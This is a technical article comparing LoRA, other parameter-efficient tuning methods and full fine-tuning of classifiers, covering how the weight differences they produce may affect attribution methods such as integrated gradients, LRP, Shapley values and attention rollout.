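# How parameter-efficient fine-tuning affects attribution and saliency explanations of classifiers

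## Fine-tuned classifiers and the methods that explain their decisions

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on labelled examples of a particular task. It can turn a language model into a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, or an image model into one that sorts photographs by what they show. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) keeps most or all of the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small set of parameters instead, most often by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). An attribution, also called a saliency explanation, is a set of scores for how much each word or image region contributed to the classifier's output. Engineers use attributions to check whether a classifier relies on sensible evidence or on accidents of its training data. Two equally accurate classifiers can have different weights, in which case their attributions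 may also differ. Few studies have directly compared attributions across tuning methods.

### From a pretrained model to a class score

Most of the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer represents each token of its input (a word, a piece of a word or, for images, a small patch) as a vector and revises these vectors layer by layer. Within a layer, an attention step mixes information between positions, using weights that depend on the tokens. A feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. The last layer outputs one vector per token, and a classifier must convert these vectors into one number per class.

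A pretrained language model is usually turned into a classifier by adding a classification head. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) places a special classification token at the start of every input and multiplies its final vector $C$ by a new matrix $W$ with one row per class. The results are the logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. In the smaller BERT model, whose vectors have 768 entries, a two-class head adds 1,536 weights to about 110 million.

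The head receives information about the sentence only through that one vector. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as a limitation because the vector discards context carried by other tokens and intermediate layers. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) instead average the final vectors of all the prompt's tokens when the model processes text in both directions. In a left-to-right model, they use the last token's vector because only that position has access to the whole text.

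A classifier can also do without a head and score label words. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, wrap the input in a pattern with a gap. The review "Funny, not bad" becomes "Funny, not bad. All in all, it was ____." A second function $v$ assigns a word to each label, for instance "great" to positive and "terrible" to negative. The score of label $l$ for input $x$ is

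$$s(l \mid x) = M(v(l) \mid P(x)),$$

where $P(x)$ is the text with the gap and $M$ is the language model's raw score for that word in the gap. A softmax over the label words alone gives the class probabilities. The appeal is that the pretrained output weights already separate "great" from "terrible", so training has a head start. With ten labelled restaurant reviews, Schick and Schütze's procedure predicted star ratings with 52.9% accuracy, against 21.1% for ordinary supervised training. With a thousand reviews the figures were 64.8% and 63.0%. (The procedure also drew on unlabelled reviews, so the label words don't deserve all the credit for the early lead.)

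An attribution method needs a single number $f(x)$ to explain, usually one class's logit or the difference between two logits, whether or not the classifier has a head. Explaining the probability instead changes the scale. For two classes, the gradient of the probability $p$ is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by $p(1-p)$, a factor close to zero whenever the classifier is confident.

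### What each tuning method trains

*Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for PEFT, gives a definition that covers the whole family. Training minimises the loss over only the parameters $\Phi$, which may be either new or a subset of the pretrained parameters $\Theta$. The methods differ in where $\Phi$ is located in the model.

Fine-tuning methods range from training only the head on a frozen backbone to full fine-tuning, which trains the head and every pretrained weight. *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) compares these two extremes on SST-2, a set of short movie-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The smaller BERT model scored 92.0% with full fine-tuning and 81.7% with a frozen backbone. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, it scored 83.5% with full fine-tuning and 42.4%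 with a frozen backbone. Devlin and colleagues caution in a footnote that the classification token's vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning, which makes the frozen backbone's lower scores less surprising.

Ben-Zaken and colleagues' method, BitFit, trains only the head and the bias terms, which are the constant vectors $b$ in steps of the form $Wx + b$. The matrices $W$ stay fixed. Biases make up 0.09% of the smaller BERT model, yet training them gave 92.1% on SST-2, matching full fine-tuning. Training an equal number of randomly chosen parameters gave 90.5%, and the gap was wider on most of the other tasks, so it matters which parameters are trained as well as how many.

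Bottleneck adapters are small new networks inside each layer. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, insert one after the attention step and one after the feed-forward step. Each adapter projects its input from size $d$ down to a much smaller size $m$, applies a nonlinearity, projects back up to $d$ and adds the result to the input. Each adapter has $2md + d + m$ parameters, or about 99,000 for $d = 768$ and $m = 64$. The adapters begin as near-identity functions, so the network initially behaves almost as it did without them. The layer-normalisation parameters and the head train alongside the adapters.

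LoRA keeps each chosen weight matrix and adds to it the product of two much smaller trained matrices. In the original design, described in *LORA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the product starts at zero, and engineers can add it into the pretrained matrix after training. The network then has the same layers as a fully fine-tuned one, which suits attribution methods that need a separate rule for every type of layer. A LoRA classifier usually also has a new head, which is not low-rank. Alderete and colleagues trained about 8.1 million LoRA parameters, compared with 396 million in full fine-tuning, but they trained the whole head under both methods. Some of the difference between any two such classifiers can therefore come from the head alone.

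QLoRA trains an ordinary LoRA update on top of pretrained weights stored at low precision, usually 4 bits each. Rounding the weights alters the backbone slightly before training starts. A comparison of QLoRA with full fine-tuning therefore varies both the precision of the backbone and the method of adapting it.

Prompt tuning keeps the network's weights fixed and trains extra input vectors. Hu and colleagues describe a similar method, prefix-embedding tuning, which places trainable embeddings before or after the prompt's tokens. The number of trained parameters is the embedding size times the number of inserted vectors. Because these vectors occupy input positions, an attribution method that divides the output among all positions assigns part of it to them, even though they correspond to no word in the review.

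### Attribution methods on one sentence

The review "Funny, not bad" is short enough to work through by hand with a deliberately crude classifier. Let $u$, $n$ and $b$ equal 1 if "funny", "not" and "bad" are present and 0 if they are absent, and let the score for the positive class be

$$f = 3nb - 2b.$$

"Bad" alone scores −2, "not bad" scores 1, and "funny" has no effect. A real transformer has a vector in place of each switch, but the same principles apply.

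The gradient $\partial f / \partial x_i$ measures how fast the score changes with input $i$. It is $3b = 3$ for "not" and $3n - 2 = 1$ for "bad". The positive value for "bad" looks wrong and isn't: next to "not", a little more of "bad" does raise the score. Input times gradient, $x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$, gives the same numbers here because every input equals 1. In a transformer it collapses a whole vector of slopes into one signed number per word. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, note that shifting the inputs by a constant can change such scores without changing the prediction, and that large gradients can obscure small ones. Integrated gradients address part of this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

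$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

With the empty sentence as the baseline, "not" gets a score of 1.5 and "bad" gets −0.5. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, which is 1 here. There is no agreed baseline for text, and a different choice gives different scores.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs: $R_j = \sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j}$. For a linear step, the shares are proportional to each input's contribution to the sum, so the score of 1 splits into −2 from the term $-2b$ and 3 from the term $3nb$. Products, which are common in attention, need a further convention. Splitting the product's relevance equally gives "not" 1.5 and "bad" −0.5, while treating "not" only as a switch gives "not" 0 and "bad" 1. Both conventions preserve the total, so preserving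 the total is not a basis for choosing between them.

Occlusion removes a feature and records the drop in the score, $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$. Without "not" the score falls from 1 to −2, a drop of 3; without "bad" it falls to 0, a drop of 1. Shapley values average this over every subset $S$ of the other features:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

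In this formula $N$ is the set of features and $n$ its size. "Not" adds 3 if "bad" is already there and 0 otherwise, so its value is 1.5. "Bad" adds −2 on its own and 1 after "not", so its value is −0.5. Exact values are hard to compute because a 20-word review has over a million subsets, so the widely used SHAP framework relies on approximations. Removing words also creates strange inputs. Few reviewers write "Funny, bad", and a classifier's response to it may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary sentences.

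Grad-CAM and attention rollout take their scores from inside the network. Grad-CAM comes from image classification, where a layer's output is a stack of maps $A^k$, each showing where one learned pattern occurs. It weights each map by $\alpha_k$, the gradient of the class score with respect to that map averaged over positions, and keeps the positive part of the sum:

$$\text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr).$$

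The result can be drawn over the image as a heat map. For the review, suppose a late layer has one feature map for "bad" and another for "bad, but negated", both active at the position of "bad", with weights −2 and 3. Grad-CAM then gives "bad" a score of 1 and "not" a score of 0. By that layer, the influence of "not" has moved to the position of "bad", and the scores don't show where it came from.

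Attention rollout uses no gradient at all. For each layer $l$ it averages the attention matrix $A_l$ with the identity matrix, to account for the part of each vector that skips the attention step. It then multiplies the results across layers and takes the row for the classification token:

$$\tilde{A}_L \cdots \tilde{A}_1, \qquad \tilde{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I).$$

Suppose the model has one layer, and the classification token's attention is 0.4 on "funny" and 0.2 each on "not", "bad" and itself. Rollout gives "funny" 0.2 and the other two words 0.1 each. It ranks "funny" first even though deleting the word changes nothing. This happens because an attention weight measures how much of a word's vector enters the mixture, not whether later steps use it. The scores are also the same for the positive and negative classes.

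| Method | funny | not | bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Input times gradient | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| LRP, products split equally | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention rollout | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

All of these numbers describe one classifier and one sentence, yet they differ even in the sign of the score for "bad". Any comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning has to use the same attribution method, baseline and conventions for both, or differences like these will be mistaken for effects of training.

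### Faithfulness, plausibility, stability and agreement

An attribution is faithful to a particular model if its scores match what that model's output depends on. Testing this requires intervening on the model or its input, for example by deleting the top-scoring words. Plausibility is how well the scores match what people mark as relevant. An attribution can easily have one property without the other. A person would probably mark "funny" as evidence that the review is positive, but for the crude classifier above, the only faithful score for "funny" is zero.

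Faithfulness and plausibility are also easily confused in practice. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, applied integrated gradients, attention rollout and SHAP to DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2. Integrated gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging", while rollout highlighted punctuation and the classification token. Kancharla concludes that integrated gradients are the more faithful method, but judged this by inspecting whether the highlighted tokens "plausibly influence" the prediction, which is close to a definition of plausibility. Rollout may well be less faithful, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

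When comparing training methods, stability is the degree to which attributions for the same input stay the same when training is repeated with another seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the head's initial values and the order of the data. Kancharla instead uses "stability" for the consistency of explanations when one trained model processes identical or similar sentences. Attribution agreement is how similar two models' attributions are for the same input. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of scores that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

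Two attributions can have low agreement and both be correct. For example, a second classifier with the score $f = u$, which depends only on "funny", also gives "Funny, not bad" a score of 1. Its integrated gradients for "funny", "not" and "bad" are 1, 0 and 0, while the first classifier's are 0, 1.5 and −0.5, so the cosine similarity of the two lists is zero. Both lists are correct because deleting "funny" lowers only the second classifier's score, and deleting "not" lowers only the first's. Like much natural text, the sentence contains more than one sufficient reason to call it positive, and the labels don't specify which one the classifier should learn to use.

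High agreement between explanations can also be misleading. Two classifiers with the same frozen backbone but different heads have identical attention weights for every input, so their attention rollout scores are identical even if they assign opposite labels.

Similar accuracy does not show whether two classifiers depend on the same words. Alderete and colleagues tuned a 400-million-parameter model to recognise unsafe prompts and, after choosing each method's learning rate by the same search, obtained a balanced accuracy of 84.45% with LoRA and 84.07% with full fine-tuning. At the conventional learning rates they had fixed beforehand, LoRA trailed by about 2 points and its accuracy varied far more between seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.99 points over 15 seeds, against 0.39 for full fine-tuning. After the search, LoRA's standard deviation fell to 0.65. If attributions respond to the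 learning rate as accuracy did, anyone comparing the methods without tuning it would mistake the effect of a poorly chosen learning rate for an effect of LoRA. An agreement score between LoRA and full fine-tuning also means little unless it is compared with the agreement between two seeds of the same method.

### Direct and indirect evidence

Direct evidence of how LoRA affects explanations comes from comparing the attributions of a LoRA-tuned classifier with those of a fully fine-tuned classifier built from the same pretrained model. Results on classifiers tuned with BitFit or bottleneck adapters are less direct evidence, because those methods train parameters in other parts of the model. Results on text generators are less direct still, even when the generator uses LoRA.

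A generator produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones as well as on the input. Explaining a whole answer therefore means combining a list of attribution scores for each token, a step that classifiers don't need. Training also differs, because a classification head learns its projection from scratch, whereas a generator fine-tuned with LoRA typically keeps its pretrained output layer. The LoRA update then has to shift probability towards the right tokens in a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

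The effect of replacing a classification head with a generated answer seems to depend on the answer's length. When Alderete and colleagues replaced the head with a single generated verdict, accuracy rose by 0.67 points with LoRA and 0.57 with full fine-tuning, both within the noise. When they also trained the model to write a one-sentence reason after the verdict, accuracy rose by 4.00 points with LoRA and 1.27 with full fine-tuning, which closed the gap between the two methods. These results suggest that a classifier that scores label words is a reasonable substitute for one with a head, and that a model trained on long answers may not be, although attributions might behave differently from accuracy.

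Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, found that language models with 7 billion parameters can have strong and unpredictable preferences for particular answer tokens used as labels, under both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Reordering the options or switching to rarer tokens did not remove these preferences. A constant preference drops out of the gradient, but it can change which answer the model chooses and therefore which answer is explained. If the preference varies with the wording of the input, it also affects the attribution scores.

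*LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (2026) provides indirect evidence by comparing attributions from generative models tuned on building rules with full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA. Over 79 test samples, the average cosine similarity was 0.451 between LoRA and QLoRA, and 0.288 and 0.293 for the two pairs that include full fine-tuning. This is a reason to expect that the tuning method can affect attributions. The numbers can't be assumed to hold for a sentiment classifier, because it outputs one score and has a new head.

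## What low-rank fine-tuning changes in the weights

Every attribution method described above computes its scores from a trained network, so any effect of LoRA on attributions starts as a difference in weights. LoRA can change each chosen matrix along only a few directions, while full fine-tuning has no such limit. The two methods produce measurably different matrices even when the classifiers have nearly the same accuracy. It is harder to establish whether those classifiers also reach their predictions in different ways.

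### The LoRA update

Take a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. It turns an input vector of $n$ numbers into an output vector of $m$ numbers. LoRA replaces it with

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $m$ and $n$, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the scale of the update. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. For a 768 by 768 matrix at rank 8, they have 6,144 entries each, or 12,288 together, against 589,824 in $W_0$. That is about 2%.

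The simplest case is rank 1, where $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a^\top$. For an input $x$, the update adds $\alpha(a^\top x)\,b$ to the layer's output. This shifts the output along $b$ by an amount that depends on the component of $x$ along $a$. If $x$ is orthogonal to $a$, the layer's output is the same as before training. At rank $r$, there are up to r independent input directions and up to r independent output directions. "Low-rank" describes the update, not the sum $W$, which usually still has full rank because $W_0$ does.

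The product starts at zero because engineers usually set $B$ to zero and $A$ to random values. This choice shapes the first training step. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight matrix and $\eta$ the learning rate. Full fine-tuning by plain gradient descent changes the matrix by $-\eta G$. Under LoRA, the gradient for $A$ contains $B$ as a factor, so $A$ doesn't move at first and only $B$ does. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, derive the resulting change:

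$$\Delta W = -\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 G A_0^\top A_0.$$

Multiplying by $A_0^\top A_0$ discards every part of $G$ outside the span of $r$ random input directions. From the second step $A$ trains too, so the update can move away from those directions, but runs with different seeds start from different directions.

Comparing the $A$ matrices of two training runs entry by entry would be a mistake, because different factors can produce the same weight update. For any invertible $r$ by $r$ matrix $M$, the factors $BM$ and $M^{-1}A$ have the same product as $B$ and $A$. Doubling $B$ and halving $A$, for example, changes nothing in the network. *CoRe-MoE* (2026), which concerns models trained on a succession of tasks, therefore compares the spaces spanned by the columns of $B$ and the rows of $A$, which are the same for every such pair of factors.

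Two LoRA experiments at the same rank can differ a good deal, because the formula leaves several choices open. Engineers can apply LoRA to the attention matrices alone or to the feed-forward matrices as well. They must also choose $\alpha$. A common rule is $\alpha = 2r$, which keeps the multiplier $\alpha/r$ at 2 for every rank. Alderete and colleagues applied LoRA to every linear projection in the attention and feed-forward steps at rank 16, with $\alpha = 64$. They also divided $\alpha$ by $\sqrt{r}$ instead of $r$, a variant meant to stop gradients from shrinking at high ranks. This gave a multiplier of 16, where the ordinary formula gives 4.

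The classification head has no rank limit and can make up a sizeable share of a LoRA classifier's trained parameters. In Alderete and colleagues' models, the head was a 1,024 by 1,024 layer followed by a small projection to two classes. It had about 1.05 million weights, more than a tenth of the trained parameters.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the matrices that LoRA and full fine-tuning produce. Their main tool is the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum

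$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each term multiplies the input's component along the direction $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along the direction $u_i$. The $u_i$ are orthogonal to one another, as are the $v_i$. Sorting the terms by decreasing $\sigma_i$ puts the directions that contribute most to the matrix first.

They trained RoBERTa-base, a model with the same general design as BERT, on six classification tasks, so this part of their evidence concerns LoRA in a classifier. LoRA and full fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on most tasks. On SST-2, full fine-tuning reached 94.4% and LoRA between 94.2% and 94.7% at ranks from 1 to 64. On MNLI, full fine-tuning reached 87.5% and LoRA between 86.8% and 87.4%. On two tests of common-sense reasoning, LoRA at rank 64 trailed full fine-tuning by more than 3 points.

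For each matrix, the procedure takes the ten highest-ranked output directions after tuning and compares each one with every output direction of the pretrained matrix. A tuned direction $y_j$ is an intruder dimension if even its best match among the pretrained directions $x_i$ is poor:

$$\max_i |\cos(y_j, x_i)| < \varepsilon.$$

(The absolute value is needed because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary.) A vector can have a low cosine with every singular vector of a matrix, even though those vectors together span the space. In two dimensions the largest cosine is at least 0.71, but in $n$ dimensions it can be as low as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.036 for $n = 768$. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, it is typically only about 0.12. If training adds a large enough term in a random direction to a matrix, that direction becomes one of the matrix's top singular vectors, and therefore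 an intruder.

LoRA produced many intruder dimensions in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16. Full fine-tuning made small adjustments to the existing directions and produced almost no intruders among the top ten singular vectors, even with $\varepsilon$ at 0.6 to 0.9. Shuttleworth and colleagues found the same contrast in generative models with 7 billion parameters, where intruders appeared at ranks up to at least 256 and were absent at rank 2,048 in a model trained on mathematics. But in a generator trained on code, LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar numbers of intruders when the count covered all singular vectors, not just the top ones.

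The learning rate may explain part of the fall in intruders with rank. For the RoBERTa classifiers, the researchers set $\alpha = 2r$ and held the product of $\alpha$ and the learning rate fixed, so the learning rate fell from 0.0012 at rank 1 to about 0.00002 at rank 64, close to the 0.00001 of full fine-tuning. In a separate experiment at rank 8, larger learning rates produced more intruders at similar accuracy. With $\alpha$ fixed at 8, intruders appeared at every rank, even the highest. That would fit this explanation if the researchers also held the product fixed in those runs, because the learning rate would then not have fallen with rank.

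Multiplying two trained matrices also seems to contribute to intruder dimensions. When the researchers froze a random $A$ whose singular values were all 1 and trained only $B$, the number of high-ranking intruders dropped sharply. Multiplying two matrices tends to exaggerate the differences between strong and weak directions, so a few directions dominate the update. Full fine-tuning spreads its change over more directions. On MNLI, its effective rank, an estimate of how many directions an update uses, was consistently above 400. LoRA at rank 768 could in principle have matched that, but its effective rank was lower, above 100 with $\alpha = 2r$ and well below 100 with $\alpha = 8$.

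To find out what intruders do, Shuttleworth and colleagues rescaled the strongest one in each matrix after training:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the total change from training, $\lambda = 1$ leaves the tuned matrix unchanged, and $\lambda = 0$ removes the intruder. They measured task accuracy and forgetting, which is the rise in the model's error on a sample of its pretraining text. The table gives percentage changes relative to the unaltered classifier. In QQP, the classifier judges whether two questions are duplicates, and in FEVER, whether evidence supports a claim.

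| Task and rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.1 | Forgetting, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, rank 1 | −0.6 | −11.0 | −18.7 | −13.3 |
| MNLI, rank 8 | −0.2 | −14.5 | −5.1 | −24.7 |
| QQP, rank 1 | −0.4 | −28.9 | −8.6 | −35.5 |
| QQP, rank 8 | 0.0 | −33.2 | −3.3 | −52.0 |
| FEVER, rank 1 | +0.6 | −8.7 | −11.1 | −10.3 |
| FEVER, rank 8 | +1.3 | −9.7 | −5.6 | −14.6 |

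Reducing the intruders by 30% barely lowered accuracy and reversed up to a third of the forgetting. Shrinking a neighbouring pretrained direction instead, as a control, worsened both forgetting and accuracy. This is good evidence that intruders cause forgetting, but weaker evidence that the classifier can do without them, since removing 90% of them reduced its accuracy by up to 18.7% at rank 1. Accuracy also depends only on which class has the highest logit, so a 30% reduction could change the logits of most inputs without changing many predicted labels.

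Across training runs on MNLI, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting and no significant correlation with test accuracy. Two LoRA classifiers with the same test score can therefore have quite different weights. The seed hardly affected the number of intruders over five runs, though the directions themselves could still have differed.

### Why different weights need not mean different circuits

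A circuit is a set of a network's components, such as attention heads and feed-forward steps, together with the connections through which they produce a particular behaviour. Two networks can have different weight matrices and the same circuit. An exact example is available inside a single attention head. The head uses a value matrix $W_V$ to turn each token's vector into a shorter one, say of 64 numbers. It averages these short vectors with its attention weights and then uses an output matrix $W_O$ to turn the result back into a full-length vector. Now let $R$ be a rotation of the 64-dimensional space, and replace the two matrices with

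$$W_V' = R\,W_V, \qquad W_O' = W_O R^\top.$$

Since $R^\top R$ is the identity, the head's output is unchanged for any input, but its value matrix has new output directions. We can choose $R$ so that each new direction has a cosine of exactly 1/8, in absolute value, with every old one. By the definition above, with $\varepsilon$ set at 0.5, all 64 new directions would then be intruder dimensions of the value matrix.

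Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a rotation, and the rescaling experiments show that intruder dimensions in real fine-tuned models change the outputs on ordinary text. Still, the example is a reason not to infer a change of mechanism from the singular vectors alone.

A difference between two matrices matters only for the vectors that reach them. If film reviews never produce a vector with a component along $a$, a rank-1 update has no effect on reviews, however large its singular value. It may well affect other text, which is one way a classifier could forget without losing accuracy on its own task. Conversely, because attention weights come from a softmax, a small change in the model's weights can move most of the attention from one token to another when their scores are nearly equal.

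A weight difference's effect on attributions depends on how it acts on the inputs being explained, including how it changes the input gradients. The singular vectors alone don't determine that effect.

### Circuits and features after fine-tuning

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied circuits directly in generative models that learned arithmetic. They ran each model on a prompt and a corrupted version of it, such as one with addition changed to subtraction. They scored each connection by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two prompts by the average gradient over five steps between them. This applies the idea behind integrated gradients to internal connections instead of words. The top 5% of connections formed the circuit, which recovered over 80% of the full model's performance on most tasks.

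The researchers repeated the search at successive checkpoints and counted how many components and connections had entered or left the circuit since the previous one. Under LoRA, connections changed at two to three times the rate of components on three of the tasks. Both rates fell as accuracy rose. Full fine-tuning showed very similar trends.

LoRA and full fine-tuning could show similar trends and still produce different circuits, because the measure records how much of a circuit changed, not which parts. Two training runs could each replace 30% of their connections, start changing more slowly at the same checkpoint and finish with few new connections in common. Wang and colleagues could have detected this with Jaccard similarity, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They used it to test how much a circuit changed when they perturbed the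 data, but not to compare the final circuits from LoRA and full fine-tuning.

Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *How Much is Too Much?*, come closer to comparing the fully trained models. They tuned generative models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer questions, then switched off one attention head at a time and recorded the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer. In both the LoRA and the fully fine-tuned versions, only a few heads mattered much, mostly in the middle and later layers, and the two versions appeared to rely on different heads. However, they used the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning, which usually need very different ones, and the fully fine-tuned models scored about 4 to 5 points lower than the LoRA models on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. The apparent difference in heads may therefore partly reflect how well each model was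 trained.

Wang, He and Ling (2026), in *From Behavior to Geometry*, examined whether LoRA reshapes the directions in a model's internal vectors that already separate a word's meanings or creates new ones. They studied word-sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses, and found that LoRA created new directions, concentrated in the middle layers and at the token positions critical for the task. The model was generative, but the task is close to classification, so the result is more relevant here than one about free text. The new directions could explain why LoRA improved performance within a domain more than across domains. A new direction at the ambiguous word doesn't necessarily mean that an attribution should show a new reason for the prediction, because the model may just be separating the same evidence more cleanly.

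An update can also use far fewer directions than its rank allows. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examines the vectors that LoRA adds to one component of a generative model, using 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated description of the battle of Trafalgar. On all but one of the tasks plotted together, almost all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the update pushed nearly every token along the same line in both texts. If it also pushed them all in the same direction by the same amount, it would be equivalent to a trained bias term. BitFit, which trains only the biases and the head, matched full fine-tuning on SST-2, so an update of this kind might be enough for a simple sentiment classifier. The generative result doesn't show that LoRA classifiers work this way.

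Prasanth K's *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) makes the most dramatic geometric claim of the 2026 studies but is the least informative. The study tuned the 9-billion-parameter generative model Gemma-2-9B with LoRA at ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32, subtracted the original model's internal vectors from the tuned model's, and trained sparse autoencoders on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The study then compared the 256 main directions of each new dictionary with those of existing dictionaries for the original model. The angles between the two sets averaged 73.7° and varied little with rank. The best match for a typical dictionary entry had a cosine of about 0.066. Prasanth K concludes that LoRA features are geometrically separate from those of the base model.

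Those numbers are close to what chance would give. Two random 256-dimensional subspaces of a 3,584-dimensional space, the size of Gemma's internal vectors, have an average angle of about 77° between them. Each entry is the best match from 16,384 comparisons, and for random directions that match typically has a cosine of about 0.066, the same as the observed value. The paper's expected cosine of roughly zero is right only for a single random pair. An angle that stays near 74° at every rank is therefore poor evidence of a stable property of LoRA. The comparison also lacks a fully fine-tuned model, all runs used one seed, and the tuned models gave the same outputs as the original on test prompts. The paper also reports that the average size of the differences grew about eighteenfold between layer 5 and layer 38 of the rank-4 model, as changes from successive layers accumulated. A difference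 late in the network thus reflects many LoRA updates and the layers between them, not the single product $BAx$ in the paper's formula.

The weight comparisons show that LoRA and full fine-tuning change a classifier's weights differently. The evidence about circuits and features is mixed and comes from generative models. None of these experiments compares the final circuits of a LoRA classifier and a fully fine-tuned one with the same accuracy.

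### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning in accuracy

Two classifiers' attributions can differ simply because one classifier is worse, so it helps to know when LoRA should perform as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* argues that fine-tuning datasets are small compared with pretraining data, so it seems wasteful to update every weight to record what they teach. According to chrisg777's notes on that work, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, the dataset should be small or medium-sized, LoRA should cover the feed-forward matrices as well as attention, and batches shouldn't be very large. The best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the experiments, estimates that a well-configured LoRA run uses about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning.

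mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, an outside replication on a 4-billion-parameter model, supports most of this. It reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning when data were scarce and that LoRA's best learning rate was again about ten times that of full fine-tuning. According to chrisg777's notes, the factor of ten holds at any rank, but in the replication's supervised runs lower ranks needed lower learning rates.

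Rank matters more as the task gets harder, and an update that is nearly large enough for easy problems can be too small for hard ones. In Wang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, full fine-tuning reached 96.8% accuracy on sums with numbers up to 100, while LoRA reached 94.4% at rank 2 and 97.4% at rank 32. With numbers up to 500, full fine-tuning reached 63.6%, while LoRA reached 55.6% at rank 2 and 69.7% at rank 32.

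These results are all for generators. Alderete and colleagues ran the most careful test on classifiers, and it shows that following the rules of thumb isn't always enough. They used about 29,000 training prompts, applied LoRA to every linear layer, used batches of 16 and set LoRA's learning rate at ten times that of full fine-tuning, but LoRA still trailed full fine-tuning. Their later search over six learning rates for the encoder, the version that processes text in both directions, explains why. The best rates were again a factor of ten apart, but both were a quarter of the preset values. Full fine-tuning lost only 0.2 points of validation accuracy at the preset rate, while LoRA lost 3.4. At five times the preset rate, LoRA dropped to 68.0% and full fine-tuning to 83.2%. The unusually large multiplier of 16 may have contributed to LoRA's sensitivity, though the experiment doesn't isolate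 its effect.

The output format also mattered. LoRA's deficit of just under 3 points in the left-to-right model disappeared once the model also learned to write a reason after its verdict. A sentence of the same length with no content brought no such gain, so the extra training tokens alone can't explain it. However, the researchers didn't tune the learning rates of the left-to-right models. Tuning closed the gap in the encoder without any written reasons, so a better learning rate might have narrowed the gap here too.

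Models with nearly equal test accuracy can behave differently on other data. The two models trained to give reasons scored 82.7% with LoRA and 82.6% with full fine-tuning on held-out prompts from the same collection. On a different set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the LoRA model wrongly flagged 29.1% and the fully fine-tuned model 34.2%. On toxic prompts, they correctly flagged 88.4% and 93.0%. The fully fine-tuned model flagged more of both kinds, which could mean that it depends on different words or only that it has a lower threshold for calling a prompt unsafe.

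## How a weight change reaches the attribution

A LoRA update changes a classifier's input gradients directly, because the gradient passes through the updated matrix. It also changes them indirectly, because later layers receive different activations and so have different slopes. The update's rank limits only the direct change. A linear model has no indirect change, but training runs that fit the data equally well can still end with different attributions. Under layer-wise relevance propagation, the scores can also depend on whether the engineer has added the update to the pretrained matrix, although the classifier computes the same function either way.

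### The gradient through one adapted layer

Suppose the adapted layer comes first in the network. It turns the input $x$ into $h = Wx$, and the remaining layers turn $h$ into the score $f(x) = g(Wx)$. Write $\delta$ for the gradient of the score with respect to $h$. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

$$\nabla_x f = W^\top \delta.$$

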